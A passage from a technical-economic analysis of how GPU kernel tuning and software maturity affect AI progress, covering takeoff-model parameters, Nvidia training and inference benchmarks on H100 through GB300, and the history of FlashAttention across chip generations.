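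The table shows the effect of a 50% gain in utilization for several values of r. It keeps λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, varies r by changing β, and leaves out the ceiling. Software initially doubles every 11 days, which is Davidson and Houlden's recent doubling time of three months divided by their median boost of 8.

| r | Effect of the gain | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Software eventually 3.4 times as high | Half the extra doublings arrive within 2.4 months |
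| 0.9 | Software eventually about 1,500 times as high | Half the extra doublings arrive within 14 months |
| 1 | Growth rate 27.5% higher | Permanent |
| 1.2 | Blow-up comes sooner | After 8.5 months instead of 10.8 |
| 2 | Blow-up comes sooner | After 2.8 months instead of 3.6 |

The second row shows that a level effect can be hard to tell from a growth effect. When r is 0.9, a single kernel improvement makes software grow faster for years than it otherwise would, although growth slows with or without the improvement.

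The r of 0.6 may be the most relevant to current AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. This is 60% of the threshold, equivalent to an r of about 0.6, though they think the figure has been rising. By their estimate, a utilization gain today has a level effect, and the loop makes that effect a few times larger than the gain itself.

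None of the cases changes r, because m does not appear in λα/β, so better kernels can't make a fading loop accelerate. If software has a ceiling, even the large multiples in the table eventually disappear, since both paths approach the same limit. The company then keeps only the direct gain of chips that do 1.5 times as much work.

This analysis treats better kernels like extra chips. Davidson and Houlden define software as everything other than additional compute, so they would count the gain in S. It would then move the company 1.5 times further along the software path but leave the compute for experiments unchanged. With an r of 1.2, that would bring the blow-up forward by about a week instead of more than two months. Treating the gain as extra chips seems more realistic, because a faster kernel also speeds up experiments and doesn't use up ideas for better learning algorithms.

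The 27.5% estimate may be too low or too high. A company could use better kernels to make each AI think faster instead of running more copies. Davidson and Houlden value faster thinking more highly because one fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Their exponents would then give a speedup of about 38%. But if research is harder to divide up than they assume, with a λ of 0.3 for example, the same kernels would speed up progress by only 13%. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this difficulty for the feedback loop as a whole.

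### A shorter lag

In a model with fixed chips, faster tuning helps only with chips that are still new when AI takes over the research. Faster tuning lets research speed up earlier but has no further effect once the software for those chips is mature.

During a fast takeoff, a company could have a nearly fixed set of chips. With an r of 1.2, the blow-up in the table comes after less than a year. Nvidia's last two chip generations in Epoch AI's data came 17 or 18 months apart, so a company might see one new generation in that time, or none.

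Over longer periods the number and quality of chips do grow, and the lag matters again. Extending the model is simple if new chips add to both AI labor and experiments. For r below 1, software then settles at a steady growth rate:

growth rate of S = λ × (growth rate of compute) / (β − λα)

With an r of 0.6, software grows three times as fast as compute. The lag does not appear in the formula, so shortening it is again a level effect, although the loop amplifies it. The 30% gain from cutting a 12-month lag to 3 months would eventually raise the level of software to about 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. Compute and software would then both grow at their old rates.

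In GATE, every new chip benefits immediately from the current level of software. Adding the lag would affect the third term, the one for new chips, because recently bought chips would provide less than their full H × S until their software matured.

### A higher ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. If software is N doublings below the ceiling at the start, then after i doublings:

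r = r₀ × (1 − i/N)

Progress accelerates as long as r is above 1. Starting from 1.2, r falls to 1 after one sixth of the available doublings, and software improves more and more slowly over the remaining five sixths. With a starting value of 2.4, progress would accelerate for seven twelfths of the doublings.

They estimate that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or 20 to 53 doublings, after AI takes over the research. At the midpoint of 11 orders of magnitude, progress would stop accelerating after efficiency had improved about 70-fold, a little less than two orders of magnitude.

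Progress accelerates only mildly in this median case. The model measures progress in doublings of AI labor, which happen about twice as often as doublings of training efficiency. Running its equations with the median values gives about 12 doublings of AI labor before r falls to 1, and progress is then about a quarter faster than at the start. A 50% utilization gain has about the same effect. Most of the speed comes from the initial boost when AI takes over the research.

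Utilization has much less room to improve than software as a whole. A company at 50% of peak has at most one doubling left, compared with the 20 to 53 doublings the model assumes for training efficiency. If kernel improvement were its own feedback loop, with an r of 1.2 and one doubling available, it would stop accelerating at about 56% utilization.

The two remaining halvings of number format size would bring the total to about three doublings, if each one doubled throughput and the models still worked. To get anywhere near 20 doublings, AI would have to find ways of learning that need far fewer operations.

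Discoveries of that kind can keep r from falling, which tuning can't do. If we extend the model so that research raises the ceiling by half a doubling for every doubling of software, the remaining distance to it shrinks half as fast, and acceleration lasts for a third of the original distance instead of a sixth. If the ceiling rose as fast as the software, r would stay at 1.2 and acceleration would continue. A single increase in the ceiling only postpones the slowdown. One extra doubling of room at the start prolongs acceleration by a sixth of a doubling.

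### How solid the ceilings are

The estimate of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude starts from a comparison with the human brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully capable AI researcher takes 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore save about four orders of magnitude, with a range of two to six. They then list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do. For example, a brain receives little data for its size, and AI researchers spend most of their lives learning other things. These factors add another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Davidson and Houlden lower the top of that range to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

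The list involves a lot of guesswork, as the paper acknowledges. It also notes that the total far exceeds any training efficiency gain on record. The largest gain it cites, for matching GPT-2, was two orders of magnitude in three years.

How r declines on the way to the ceiling is just as uncertain. Davidson and Houlden say that returns might fall much sooner than they assume, or stay about the same until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. In the second case, with a starting r of 1.2 and 11 orders of magnitude available, progress would accelerate for about ten orders of magnitude instead of two.

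Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more skeptical. According to Davidson and Houlden, they doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or 3.3 doublings. If that were the limit, a final doubling of utilization would be a substantial part of the total gain, and kernels would matter much more than in a longer explosion.

### Compute for experiments

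AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their equation, Davidson and Houlden assume that labor and experiments can substitute for each other to a moderate degree, so more labor can partly make up for a lack of experiments. If they can't, adding researchers would soon stop helping and a software explosion would stall.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence on this as mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. A fixed stock of chips can support more and more research if small experiments reliably predict what works at full scale, but if only full-scale tests are informative, each one ties up a large part of the stock.

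Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments cheaper, so the same chips could run more of them as software improves. Davidson and Houlden add that the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of full-scale experiments hasn't risen much historically, yet software has improved quickly. They also cite interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The model's median values imply a somewhat larger slowdown of about 50%. The researchers were imagining a situation they hadn't worked in, so their answers are suggestive at best.

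Faster kernels increase AI labor and experiments by the same factor, so research input rises by that factor whether or not one can replace the other. Even if labor had no value at the margin and only experiments counted, a 50% gain in utilization would speed up software progress by 27.5%. But r would then be zero, because better AI would no longer speed up research, and the gain would have only a level effect. With the median β, software would end up 2.6 times as high as it would have been without the gain.

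Training time is a related obstacle, because a new generation of AI can't contribute until it has been trained, which may take months. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. He shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however much each generation improves. Better kernels can shorten training, but only up to a point. If a training run takes three months at 40% utilization, kernels that reached 80% would cut it to six weeks. Any further reduction would require more chips, faster chips or fewer operations.

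Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their model in which AI companies use part of their software progress to shorten training runs. This hardly changed the results, and the chance of fitting three years of progress into one year stayed between 56% and 57%. But that version assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, and Ord expects very fast growth to end once they can't get any shorter.

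### If better software makes chips improve faster

As long as chips improve at a fixed rate, a shorter lag raises the level of performance but not its growth rate. It could raise the growth rate too if faster software also sped up hardware progress.

Better kernels could speed up chip research by letting designers run more AI systems and simulations on the machines they already have. AI that writes kernels could also give chipmakers more freedom in their designs. Chipmakers have a reason to avoid changes that would break their customers' code, but if AI could rewrite all the important kernels in a few weeks, they could change their architectures more radically and more often.

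The difference would become large over time. Suppose chip performance doubled every 20 months instead of every 24. After 45 months, performance would be about 30% higher than on the slower path, the same gain as from cutting the lag from 12 months to 3. After ten years it would be twice as high, and the advantage would still be growing.

By Jones's reasoning, a single increase in chip design effort would have only a level effect. Lasting acceleration requires a loop in which better chips support more AI research on chips, which leads to still better chips.

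Such a loop may be stronger than the one in software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for the loop in chip technology and about 80% for the loop in chip production, where AI helps to build more chips. The estimate for chip technology is consistent with Jones's finding that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown more slowly for Moore's law than for the US economy as a whole.

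The loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, each raising research productivity in the others. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a blow-up within six years. An r below 1 for software alone therefore doesn't rule out acceleration.

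But hardware loops are slow. A new design has to be manufactured before anyone can use it for research, and GATE cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a chip factory. Kernel tuning doesn't speed up manufacturing or factory construction. Whether a shorter lag becomes a growth effect therefore depends mostly on how much of chip development AI can speed up, and on whether chipmakers respond to faster software by releasing better chips sooner.

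## Repeated benchmarks on unchanged chips

Growth theory and takeoff models both need an estimate of how much further software can improve performance on a given chip. The most direct way to get one is to train the same model on the same chips with older and newer software, so that any change in speed comes from the software.

### GPT-3 on 128 H100s

Patel and Nishball present a series of training benchmarks for a GPT-3-sized model with 175 billion parameters. The runs used 128 H100s and successive versions of Nvidia's training software from January to December 2024. The chips formed four groups of 32, each with its own copy of the model, and every training step processed 256 samples of 2,048 tokens.

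In BF16, MFU rose from 34% to 54%, which made training 57% faster. In FP8, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%, a gain of 34%. At a constant price of $1.42 per chip-hour, training on GPT-3's original 300 billion tokens in FP8 would have cost $218,000 with the January software and $162,000 with the December version.

Patel and Nishball credit Nvidia's engineers with several improvements, including faster matrix kernels and communication code that uses fewer of the chip's processing blocks. They don't say how much each contributed, so kernels alone may account for much less than 57%.

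The series also starts months after mass deployment of the H100 began. Patel and Nishball describe January 2024 as one year after that point, but they also count April 2025 as month 23, which would make January 2024 month 8. Utilization was probably below 34% when deployment began, so the staircase calculation in the growth theory section, which started from 34%, may understate the value of instant maturity.

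Real training runs do worse than these benchmarks, which Nvidia wrote and ran on its own cluster. In the same set of tests, Llama 3 405B reached about 54% in BF16 on up to 2,304 H100s. Meta reported 41% when it trained that model on 16,000 H100s, and 38% in a later phase with longer texts. Meta's run was much larger and probably used older software, so tuning alone doesn't explain the gap.

### Higher output at lower utilization

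The table shows useful arithmetic per second, in trillions of operations, calculated by multiplying each MFU figure by the H100's peak in the corresponding format.

| | BF16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | 989 | 1,979 |
| January 2024 | 336 (34%) | 584 (29.5%) |
| December 2024 | 534 (54%) | 782 (39.5%) |

January's barely tuned FP8 software did more useful work than December's BF16 software. A company that switched from BF16 to FP8 in January immediately gained 74% in useful work, more than a year of tuning added in BF16, although its MFU fell.

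By December the advantage of FP8 had shrunk to 46%, because BF16 had improved faster. FP8's advantage can't reach 100% while other work takes up part of each step. If FP8 halved the time for matrix products and changed nothing else, a 46% speedup would mean that those products took about 63% of the BF16 run. In tests with software from April 2025, Nvidia measured FP8 speedups of 30% for Llama 3 8B and 53% for Llama 3.1 405B, probably because larger models spend more of their time on large matrix products.

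### The H100's plateau

The gains on the H100 slowed from their 2024 pace. Patel and Nishball found that training Llama 3 8B became only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025.

Nvidia's *Performance Summary*, which the company updates with each release of its training software, covers a longer period. For Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s in FP8, it lists 1,524 tokens per second per chip in July 2024, 1,557 in September and 1,633 in December. The figure was again 1,633 in April 2026, 16 months later. In between, it was highest in July 2025, at 1,663, and lowest in November 2025, at 1,602. Nvidia changed the batch size and the way it divided the model among the chips over those 16 months, so differences of a few percent mean little.

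The H100 reached mature efficiency on Llama 3 70B around the end of 2024, at about 37% of its FP8 peak. It is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts (MoE), which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion per token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange much more data per unit of arithmetic.

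The H100's software was far from mature on these models. Nvidia's *Performance Summary Archive* lists 1,297 tokens per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 H100s in September 2025, up 46% from 887 two months earlier. The same chip's Llama 3 70B figure had stopped rising nine months before. The maturity lag therefore depends on both the chip and the type of model, and a new model design can lead to further software gains on an old chip.

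Some apparent gains may only reverse earlier slowdowns. Qwen3 30B, a smaller MoE model, became 77% faster on 16 H100s between two releases in early 2026, with the same settings. But it had run even faster in September 2025, though that version of the benchmark dropped some tokens. Nvidia may therefore only have fixed something that an earlier release had broken.

### The GB300's rise from 1,088 to 1,648

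The most striking recent increase is on the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports that the GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,088 trillion operations per second per chip in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026. Both numbers are in Nvidia's release data, the first in the archive and the second in the June 2026 edition. Both runs used 256 chips and MXFP8, an 8-bit format in which each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor.

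The two runs differ in one respect. The November run left out multi-token prediction, an extra part of the model that learns to predict more than one token ahead. The June run appears to include it, since it needed about 260 billion operations per token instead of 250 billion. Because each token took more operations, useful arithmetic per second rose by 51%, while tokens per second rose by 45%.

The table shows the releases in between, along with other models and chips. All figures are tokens per second per chip, and the August figures come from Nvidia's August 2026 edition. A dash means the release has no comparable entry.

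| Chip, model and format | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | 4,357 | 4,612 | 4,965 | 6,338 | 6,288 |
| GB200, DeepSeek-V3, MXFP8 | 4,018 | 3,955 | 4,193 | 4,969 | 4,912 |
| GB300, Qwen3 30B, MXFP8 | 28,934 | 30,376 | 31,470 | 45,275 | 44,544 |
| GB300, Llama 3.1 405B, FP8 | 999 | 988 | 1,036 | 1,048 | – |
| H100, Llama 3 70B, FP8 | 1,602 | 1,621 | 1,633 | – | – |

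The dense models hardly changed, while the MoE models, which had more room to improve, improved a great deal. In June, DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, ran at roughly a third of the GB300's peak 8-bit throughput, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B ran at more than half.

Most of the improvement came in one step. Qwen3 30B gained only 9% in the five months to April, which could have looked like the start of a plateau, and then 44% by June. All the MoE figures in the table fell slightly in August. That may be a real plateau, or another pause before engineers find another large improvement. Even the H100's 16 flat months show only that nobody published a better result for that model in that time.

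The benchmark conditions are also favorable for an MoE model, because Nvidia forces the tokens to spread evenly over the experts. In real training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the rest have to wait.

### What changed in the software

Before the June release, the CPU was repeatedly needed during training because the number of tokens each expert would receive wasn't known in advance. Nvidia's engineers moved the decisions that depend on those numbers onto the GPU, which could then run an entire training step from one recorded sequence of commands. Nvidia reports that this change, together with kernels that combine several operations, made training DeepSeek-V3 more than 8% faster.

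Better routing of tokens to experts added 5%. Some of the routing kernels became five times as fast, but they had taken up little of the total time. Overlapping communication with computation added 8%, and dividing the model more evenly among the chips added 4%.

These four gains multiply to about 27%, the entire improvement Nvidia reports over three months, from 1,298 to 1,648. That leaves no gain for another change Nvidia lists, which moved the attention calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Some of the gains must overlap, or Nvidia measured them from different starting points. Part of the 4% gain also came from using 8-bit numbers in the model's final layer. So although both runs are labeled MXFP8, the later one used 8-bit numbers for more of its calculations, and part of the increase came from a higher ceiling. Nvidia's figures don't show how large that part is.

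Other format changes are easier to see. GPT-OSS 120B became 72% faster on the GB300 between April and June, but it also switched from BF16 to MXFP8.

The GB200 gained 19% from April to June, compared with 28% for the GB300, partly because the GB200 has less memory. A code contribution from June, dingqingy-nv's *feat(recipe): DSV3 GB200 MXFP8 full-iter CG recipe* (2026), adapts the GB300 settings to the GB200 and has the chip recalculate part of the attention layer to save memory. One of the listed changes names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as a co-author, so people and AI systems both worked on this software. The benchmark results can't separate their contributions.

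Software also explains most of a larger gain that Nvidia claims. In its account of the record, Nvidia compares the GB300's 1,648 with an earlier 606 on the GB200 and describes the result as about three times the throughput in a single generation. The 606 dates from July 2025, and the GB200 had reached 1,292 by June 2026. Newer software and settings therefore account for a factor of 2.1, and the newer chip for a factor of 1.3.

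All these numbers come from Megatron Core, Nvidia's own training framework. Developers who use other frameworks have waited longer for similar speeds. According to Digital Citizen, DeepSeek-V3 ran at 418 tokens per second per GB300 in Google's framework JAX in January 2026, and about six months of work by Nvidia's engineers raised that to 4,082, or 1,025 trillion operations per second. That was still less than Megatron Core had achieved on the same chips in November 2025, so JAX users were more than half a year behind. In PyTorch's TorchTitan, throughput rose from 199 to 1,197 trillion operations per second.

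### Blackwell in the MLPerf training rounds

MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks with regular rounds of published results. Its training tests measure how quickly a system can train a model to a target accuracy (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*), so a faster number format helps only if the model still reaches that accuracy.

For the H100, the rounds agree with Patel and Nishball's series. Nvidia reported in 2024 that training GPT-3 on 512 H100s was 27% faster than a year earlier, thanks to better kernels, fewer interruptions by the main processor and a better division of power within the chip.

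Nvidia reports that its Blackwell GB200 trained Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.4 times as fast in round 5.1 as in round 5.0. But the earlier entry used FP8, and the later one used NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. In the April 2026 release, 256 GB200s running the same software version processed 842 tokens per second per chip for this model in FP8 and 1,136 in NVFP4, so the format alone made a 35% difference. Most of the gain between the rounds therefore probably came from a higher ceiling, and little from tuning.

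Between rounds 5.1 and 6.0, the record time for the same model fell from 10 minutes to about 7. Nvidia lists 5,120 Blackwell chips for the older result, while the newer one used 8,192. Total chip time (the number of chips multiplied by the minutes they ran) rose by 13%, so the faster time came from using more chips.

One test allows a cleaner comparison because Nvidia ran it on 512 Blackwell Ultra chips in both rounds. The test fine-tunes Llama 2 70B, meaning it trains an existing model a little further, and it took 0.40 minutes each time. This shows that half a year of software work doesn't speed up everything, though a 24-second run is weak evidence about training that lasts months.

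Round 6.1, in November 2026, included the first training results for Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor. Nvidia (2026) reports up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra, so for at least some models the new chip was already well ahead of its tuned predecessor in its first published results. This fits the staircase model better than the lag model. Koparkar expects Vera Rubin to get faster as Nvidia improves the software.

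### Inference benchmarks

Software gains have been larger for inference, the running of a trained model. In MLPerf Inference 5.1, DeepSeek-R1 processed 289,712 tokens per second on 72 GB200s, according to an October 2025 copy of Nvidia's *AI Inference*. For round 6.0, *AI Inference* lists 486,141 tokens per second on the same number of chips, 68% more. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a gain of up to 2.7 times for the GB300 between the same two rounds from software alone. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times by September 2026.

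Each "up to" figure is the best case in its round, so multiplying 2.7 by 1.6 would be wrong unless both were measured on the same model under the same test conditions.

Independent measurements also show gains. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and Nishball's benchmarks, also runs InferenceX, a continuously updated benchmark. TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) cites InferenceX data from February 2026, in which throughput per chip had doubled since October 2025 at some response speeds.

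Inference leaves more room for such gains because the arithmetic units are often not the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe an extreme case, a server of eight B200s serving a single user. Ordinary software launches thousands of kernels one after another, and the chips lose time between them. A program called TileRT combines the whole process into one kernel that runs continuously. With the language model GLM-5 in FP8, it produced 340 tokens per second for that user. The best earlier FP8 result was 114, on the newer B300.

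As SemiAnalysis points out, software can approach the limit set by memory bandwidth but can't raise it. The server can load 64 trillion bytes per second, and GLM-5 needs about 42 billion bytes of parameters per token in FP8, so the limit is roughly 1,500 tokens per second if the server produces them one at a time. With shorter inputs, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second, about a third of this limit.

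TileRT's speed comes with lower total output. It served one request at a time and produced 160 tokens per second per chip, while a conventional GB300 system produced about 240 per chip and still gave each user 154 tokens per second. The program also has to fit each model closely, and a new attention design can make much of the work useless. By August 2026, the version of GLM-5 it supported was a generation old. SemiAnalysis notes that AI coding agents speed up tuning within known patterns, but new kinds of optimization still require expert judgment.

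### AMD chips and TPUs

Nvidia's competitors have shorter release histories in these benchmarks. Google (2026) published MLPerf results for its Ironwood TPU in November 2026, but one round can't show a trend. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), AMD calls its entries for the MI350 series its most comprehensive so far. That describes how much AMD tested, not how much its software improved on a fixed chip.

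The closest substitute is a short series from InferenceX, which followed the model DeepSeek V4 for its first 43 days on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. SemiAnalysis, which runs the series, reports a hundredfold improvement within 26 days. A gain that large means the first software barely worked. The series measures how quickly engineers adapt software on existing chips to a new model, and is much too short to show how a chip's software matures.

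AMD's software seems to have trailed Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that AMD was at least six months behind on open-source software for inference across many chips, according to a summary on SemiWiki. In September 2026, AMD had the fastest system for DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf Inference, according to HardverFokusz.hu. But that system had 512 chips, while Nvidia's largest had 288, so the ranking doesn't show that AMD had caught up per chip.

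### Whether the lag is getting shorter

For dense models, Blackwell's software matured quickly. Nvidia's April 2025 edition, published when the GB200 was still new, already lists 4,035 tokens per second per chip for Llama 3 70B. A year later the figure was 4,143, 3% higher. The early figure was about 2.5 times the H100's mature level, roughly in line with the difference in peak throughput. The H100 was still improving on this model in the second half of 2024, when it gained 7%, more than a year after its mass deployment began.

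The lag looks shorter here because Nvidia's engineers had spent years tuning dense models, and much of what they had learned about dividing the work among chips carried over. The benchmark also used only 64 chips. Four months later, the GB200 NVL72 was still not ready for large training runs, and Patel and Nishball judged its progress to be slightly slower than that of earlier generations.

The lag was long for MoE models. The GB200's performance on DeepSeek-V3 rose another 19% between April and June 2026, more than a year after Nvidia published its first results for the chip. The GB300's performance leveled off in June 2026, about ten months after its release, but it started with software already tuned for the GB200.

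The rates of improvement are also inconclusive. Tokens per second rose by about 5.5% per month for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300 and by about 4% per month for GPT-3 on the H100 in BF16. But the GB300 started at roughly 22% of its peak and the H100 at 34%, so the GB300 had more room to improve. The models and number formats also differed.

Nvidia has committed to submitting Vera Rubin results to InferenceX, where SemiAnalysis could follow the same models from the chip's first months. If performance on those models levels off much sooner than it did on Blackwell, that would be better evidence of a shorter lag than any of the existing series.

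## One kernel across several chip generations: what was lost and what was kept

The history of a single kernel can show which software changes outlast a chip. Nvidia's training benchmarks combine too many changes to show this. FlashAttention has gone through four main versions since 2022, on three generations of Nvidia chips. Its developers had to rebuild some parts for each generation and could keep others, which helps separate work that shortens a maturity lag from ideas that raise a ceiling.

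### What attention computes

For each token, a language model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query by another token's key gives a score for that pair. The softmax step takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum for the row, so that the results are weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the average of the values under those weights. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, this is:

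S = Q × Kᵀ

P = softmax(S)

output = P × V

S and P have one entry for every pair of tokens. With 8,192 tokens, each matrix has 67 million entries and takes up 134 MB in a 16-bit format, and a model repeats the operation in many parallel "heads". An A100 has only about 21 MB of fast programmable memory, spread over 108 processing blocks. Standard attention therefore writes S to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes P and reads it back.

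Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoided storing S and P at all. Their kernel loads small blocks of Q, K and V, called tiles, into fast memory. It computes the scores for one tile, adds that tile's contribution to the output and discards the scores. The difficulty is that softmax divides by a sum over the whole row, which the kernel doesn't know until the last tile. It therefore keeps three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values (O). For a new tile with scores s and values v, it updates them as follows:

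m′ = max(m, largest s)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′)

O′ = e^(m − m′) × O + Σ e^(s − m′) × v

After the last tile, O/ℓ equals the output of standard attention. Subtracting the largest score keeps the exponentials from overflowing. If a later tile raises the largest score from 2 to 4, the kernel multiplies the old totals by e⁻², or about 0.14, to put them on the new scale.

Training needs the attention weights again to compute gradients, and FlashAttention recomputes them because it doesn't store them. In a test with a GPT-2 model on an A100, recomputation increased the arithmetic by 13%, but main-memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

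### Four versions on three chips

The table uses the chip release dates in Epoch AI's data. Utilization figures are shares of peak throughput in 16-bit formats.

| Version | Chip | Chip release | Kernel release | Kernel utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | May 2020 | May 2022 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | May 2020 | July 2023 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2, same code | H100 | September 2022 | July 2023 | up to 34% |
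| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | September 2022 | July 2024 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | March 2024 | about July 2025 (code), March 2026 (paper) | up to 71% |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the kernel's speed on the A100. Part of the gain came from doing less arithmetic outside the matrix products, where each operation takes about 16 times as long on that chip as one within them. The new version also spread the work on a single long text over more processing blocks and reduced the data that threads had to exchange.

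The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but the same code's best speed rose only from 230 trillion operations per second on the A100 to 335 trillion on the H100, so utilization fell by more than half. Dao expected another factor of 1.5 to 2 from the H100's new instructions. A year later, *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) achieved about that gain, reaching 740 trillion at best.

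FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 for the new chip, and it reached 1,613 trillion operations per second.

The best utilization was 73% on the A100, 75% on the H100 and 71% on the B200, so the chips' higher peak speed accounts for the entire sevenfold increase in the best attention speed after July 2023. FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 only brought utilization back to about its earlier level, but they were still worth writing because without them much of the new chips' capacity would have gone unused.

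This makes published speedups easy to misread. FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as the original, FlashAttention-3 was up to twice as fast as FlashAttention-2, and FlashAttention-4 was up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a higher-level language for writing kernels. These speedups multiply to almost 11, but the best utilization rose only from 40% to 71%, a factor of 1.8, because two of the three comparisons were with code that made poor use of a new chip. Estimating the returns to kernel research from the multiplied speedups would therefore overstate the lasting gain about sixfold.

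### How long each chip waited

One way to measure the maturity lag is to count the months until a version of FlashAttention exceeded 70% of peak.

| Chip | Version | Lag from chip release | Lag from a later starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 38 months | – |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | 22 months | 14–18 months |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 16–24 months | 3–11 months |

For the H100, the later starting date is when mass deployment began, sometime between January and May 2023 according to Patel and Nishball's figures. For the B200, it is April 2025, when Nvidia's training benchmarks already included the closely related GB200. Because these are different kinds of event, the comparison between the two chips in the last column is less precise than it looks.

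The B200's ranges come from two possible dates for the kernel. In a post about FlashAttention-4, Zadouri and colleagues say they first released the code eight months earlier, which would be around July 2025 if the post and the paper came out together. That early code may not have reached 71% yet. Counting from each chip's release, the B200's lag was six months shorter than the H100's if the first code had already reached 71%, and two months longer if the kernel didn't reach it until the paper.

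The A100's 38-month lag is hardly comparable with the others because FlashAttention did not exist for the first 24 months. Most of that lag was the time it took someone to find the method, which engineers already had when they started tuning attention for the H100.

FlashAttention was also not the only good attention kernel. On the B200, FlashAttention-4 was only 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of Nvidia's own library, cuDNN, so cuDNN users already had at least 77% of FlashAttention-4's speed. The comparison is a little unclear because Zadouri and colleagues had begun to help Nvidia add their techniques to cuDNN around that version. Later versions of cuDNN are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

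The timing also suggests that something other than attention delayed large training runs on Blackwell. The first FlashAttention-4 code was probably already public in August 2025, when Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had completed such a run on the GB200 NVL72.

To estimate the effect of such a lag, suppose a company uses an H100 for four years from its release, and attention runs at 35% of peak for the first 22 months and 75% after that. The average is 57%, so a mature kernel on the first day would have raised attention throughput by about a third. That gain is larger than the 7–19% from the staircase model for chips kept one to three years, because attention lost more of its efficiency than the benchmarked training runs did and recovered in one late step.

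### Why efficiency fell with each new chip

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their implementations might not transfer to other GPU architectures. The implementations did not transfer, because each new chip changed both the instructions and the balance between its units.

The H100 introduced matrix instructions that run while the program does other work, and a unit that copies data in the background, but FlashAttention-2 used neither. Ordinary matrix multiplication kernels already reached 80–90% of the H100's peak, so the chip itself did not limit FlashAttention-2's speed.

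Shah and colleagues assigned some groups of threads only to loading data and others only to computing. They also overlapped one tile's softmax with another tile's matrix products. In their tests, the complete kernel ran at 661 trillion operations per second, compared with 582 without the overlap and 570 without separate loading and computing threads. Both reduced versions were still much faster than FlashAttention-2, which reached 335, so most of the recovery probably came from the new instructions and the other changes.

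From the H100 to the B200, peak matrix throughput rose from 1 to 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, but each processing block still computes exponentials at the same rate and still gets 128 bytes per cycle from shared memory, the small, fast memory that supplies the matrix units. The table shows the effect on a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each containing 128 numbers. It also includes the B300, which doubled the rate for exponentials.

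| Cycles per tile | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |

If a kernel did the matrix products and the exponentials one after the other, a tile would take 3,072 cycles on the H100 and 2,048 on the B200, so doubling the matrix throughput would make attention only 1.5 times as fast per cycle. With perfect overlap, it would be twice as fast. But on the B200, unlike on the H100, any delay in the exponentials would then delay the whole tile.

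Computing gradients is limited by the other fixed rate, shared-memory bandwidth. The five matrix products for each tile take 2,560 cycles in total, but Zadouri and colleagues calculate that a straightforward version needs 3,328 cycles for its shared-memory traffic. With that much traffic, the matrix units can be busy at most 77% of the time, however the work is scheduled.

### How FlashAttention-4 responded

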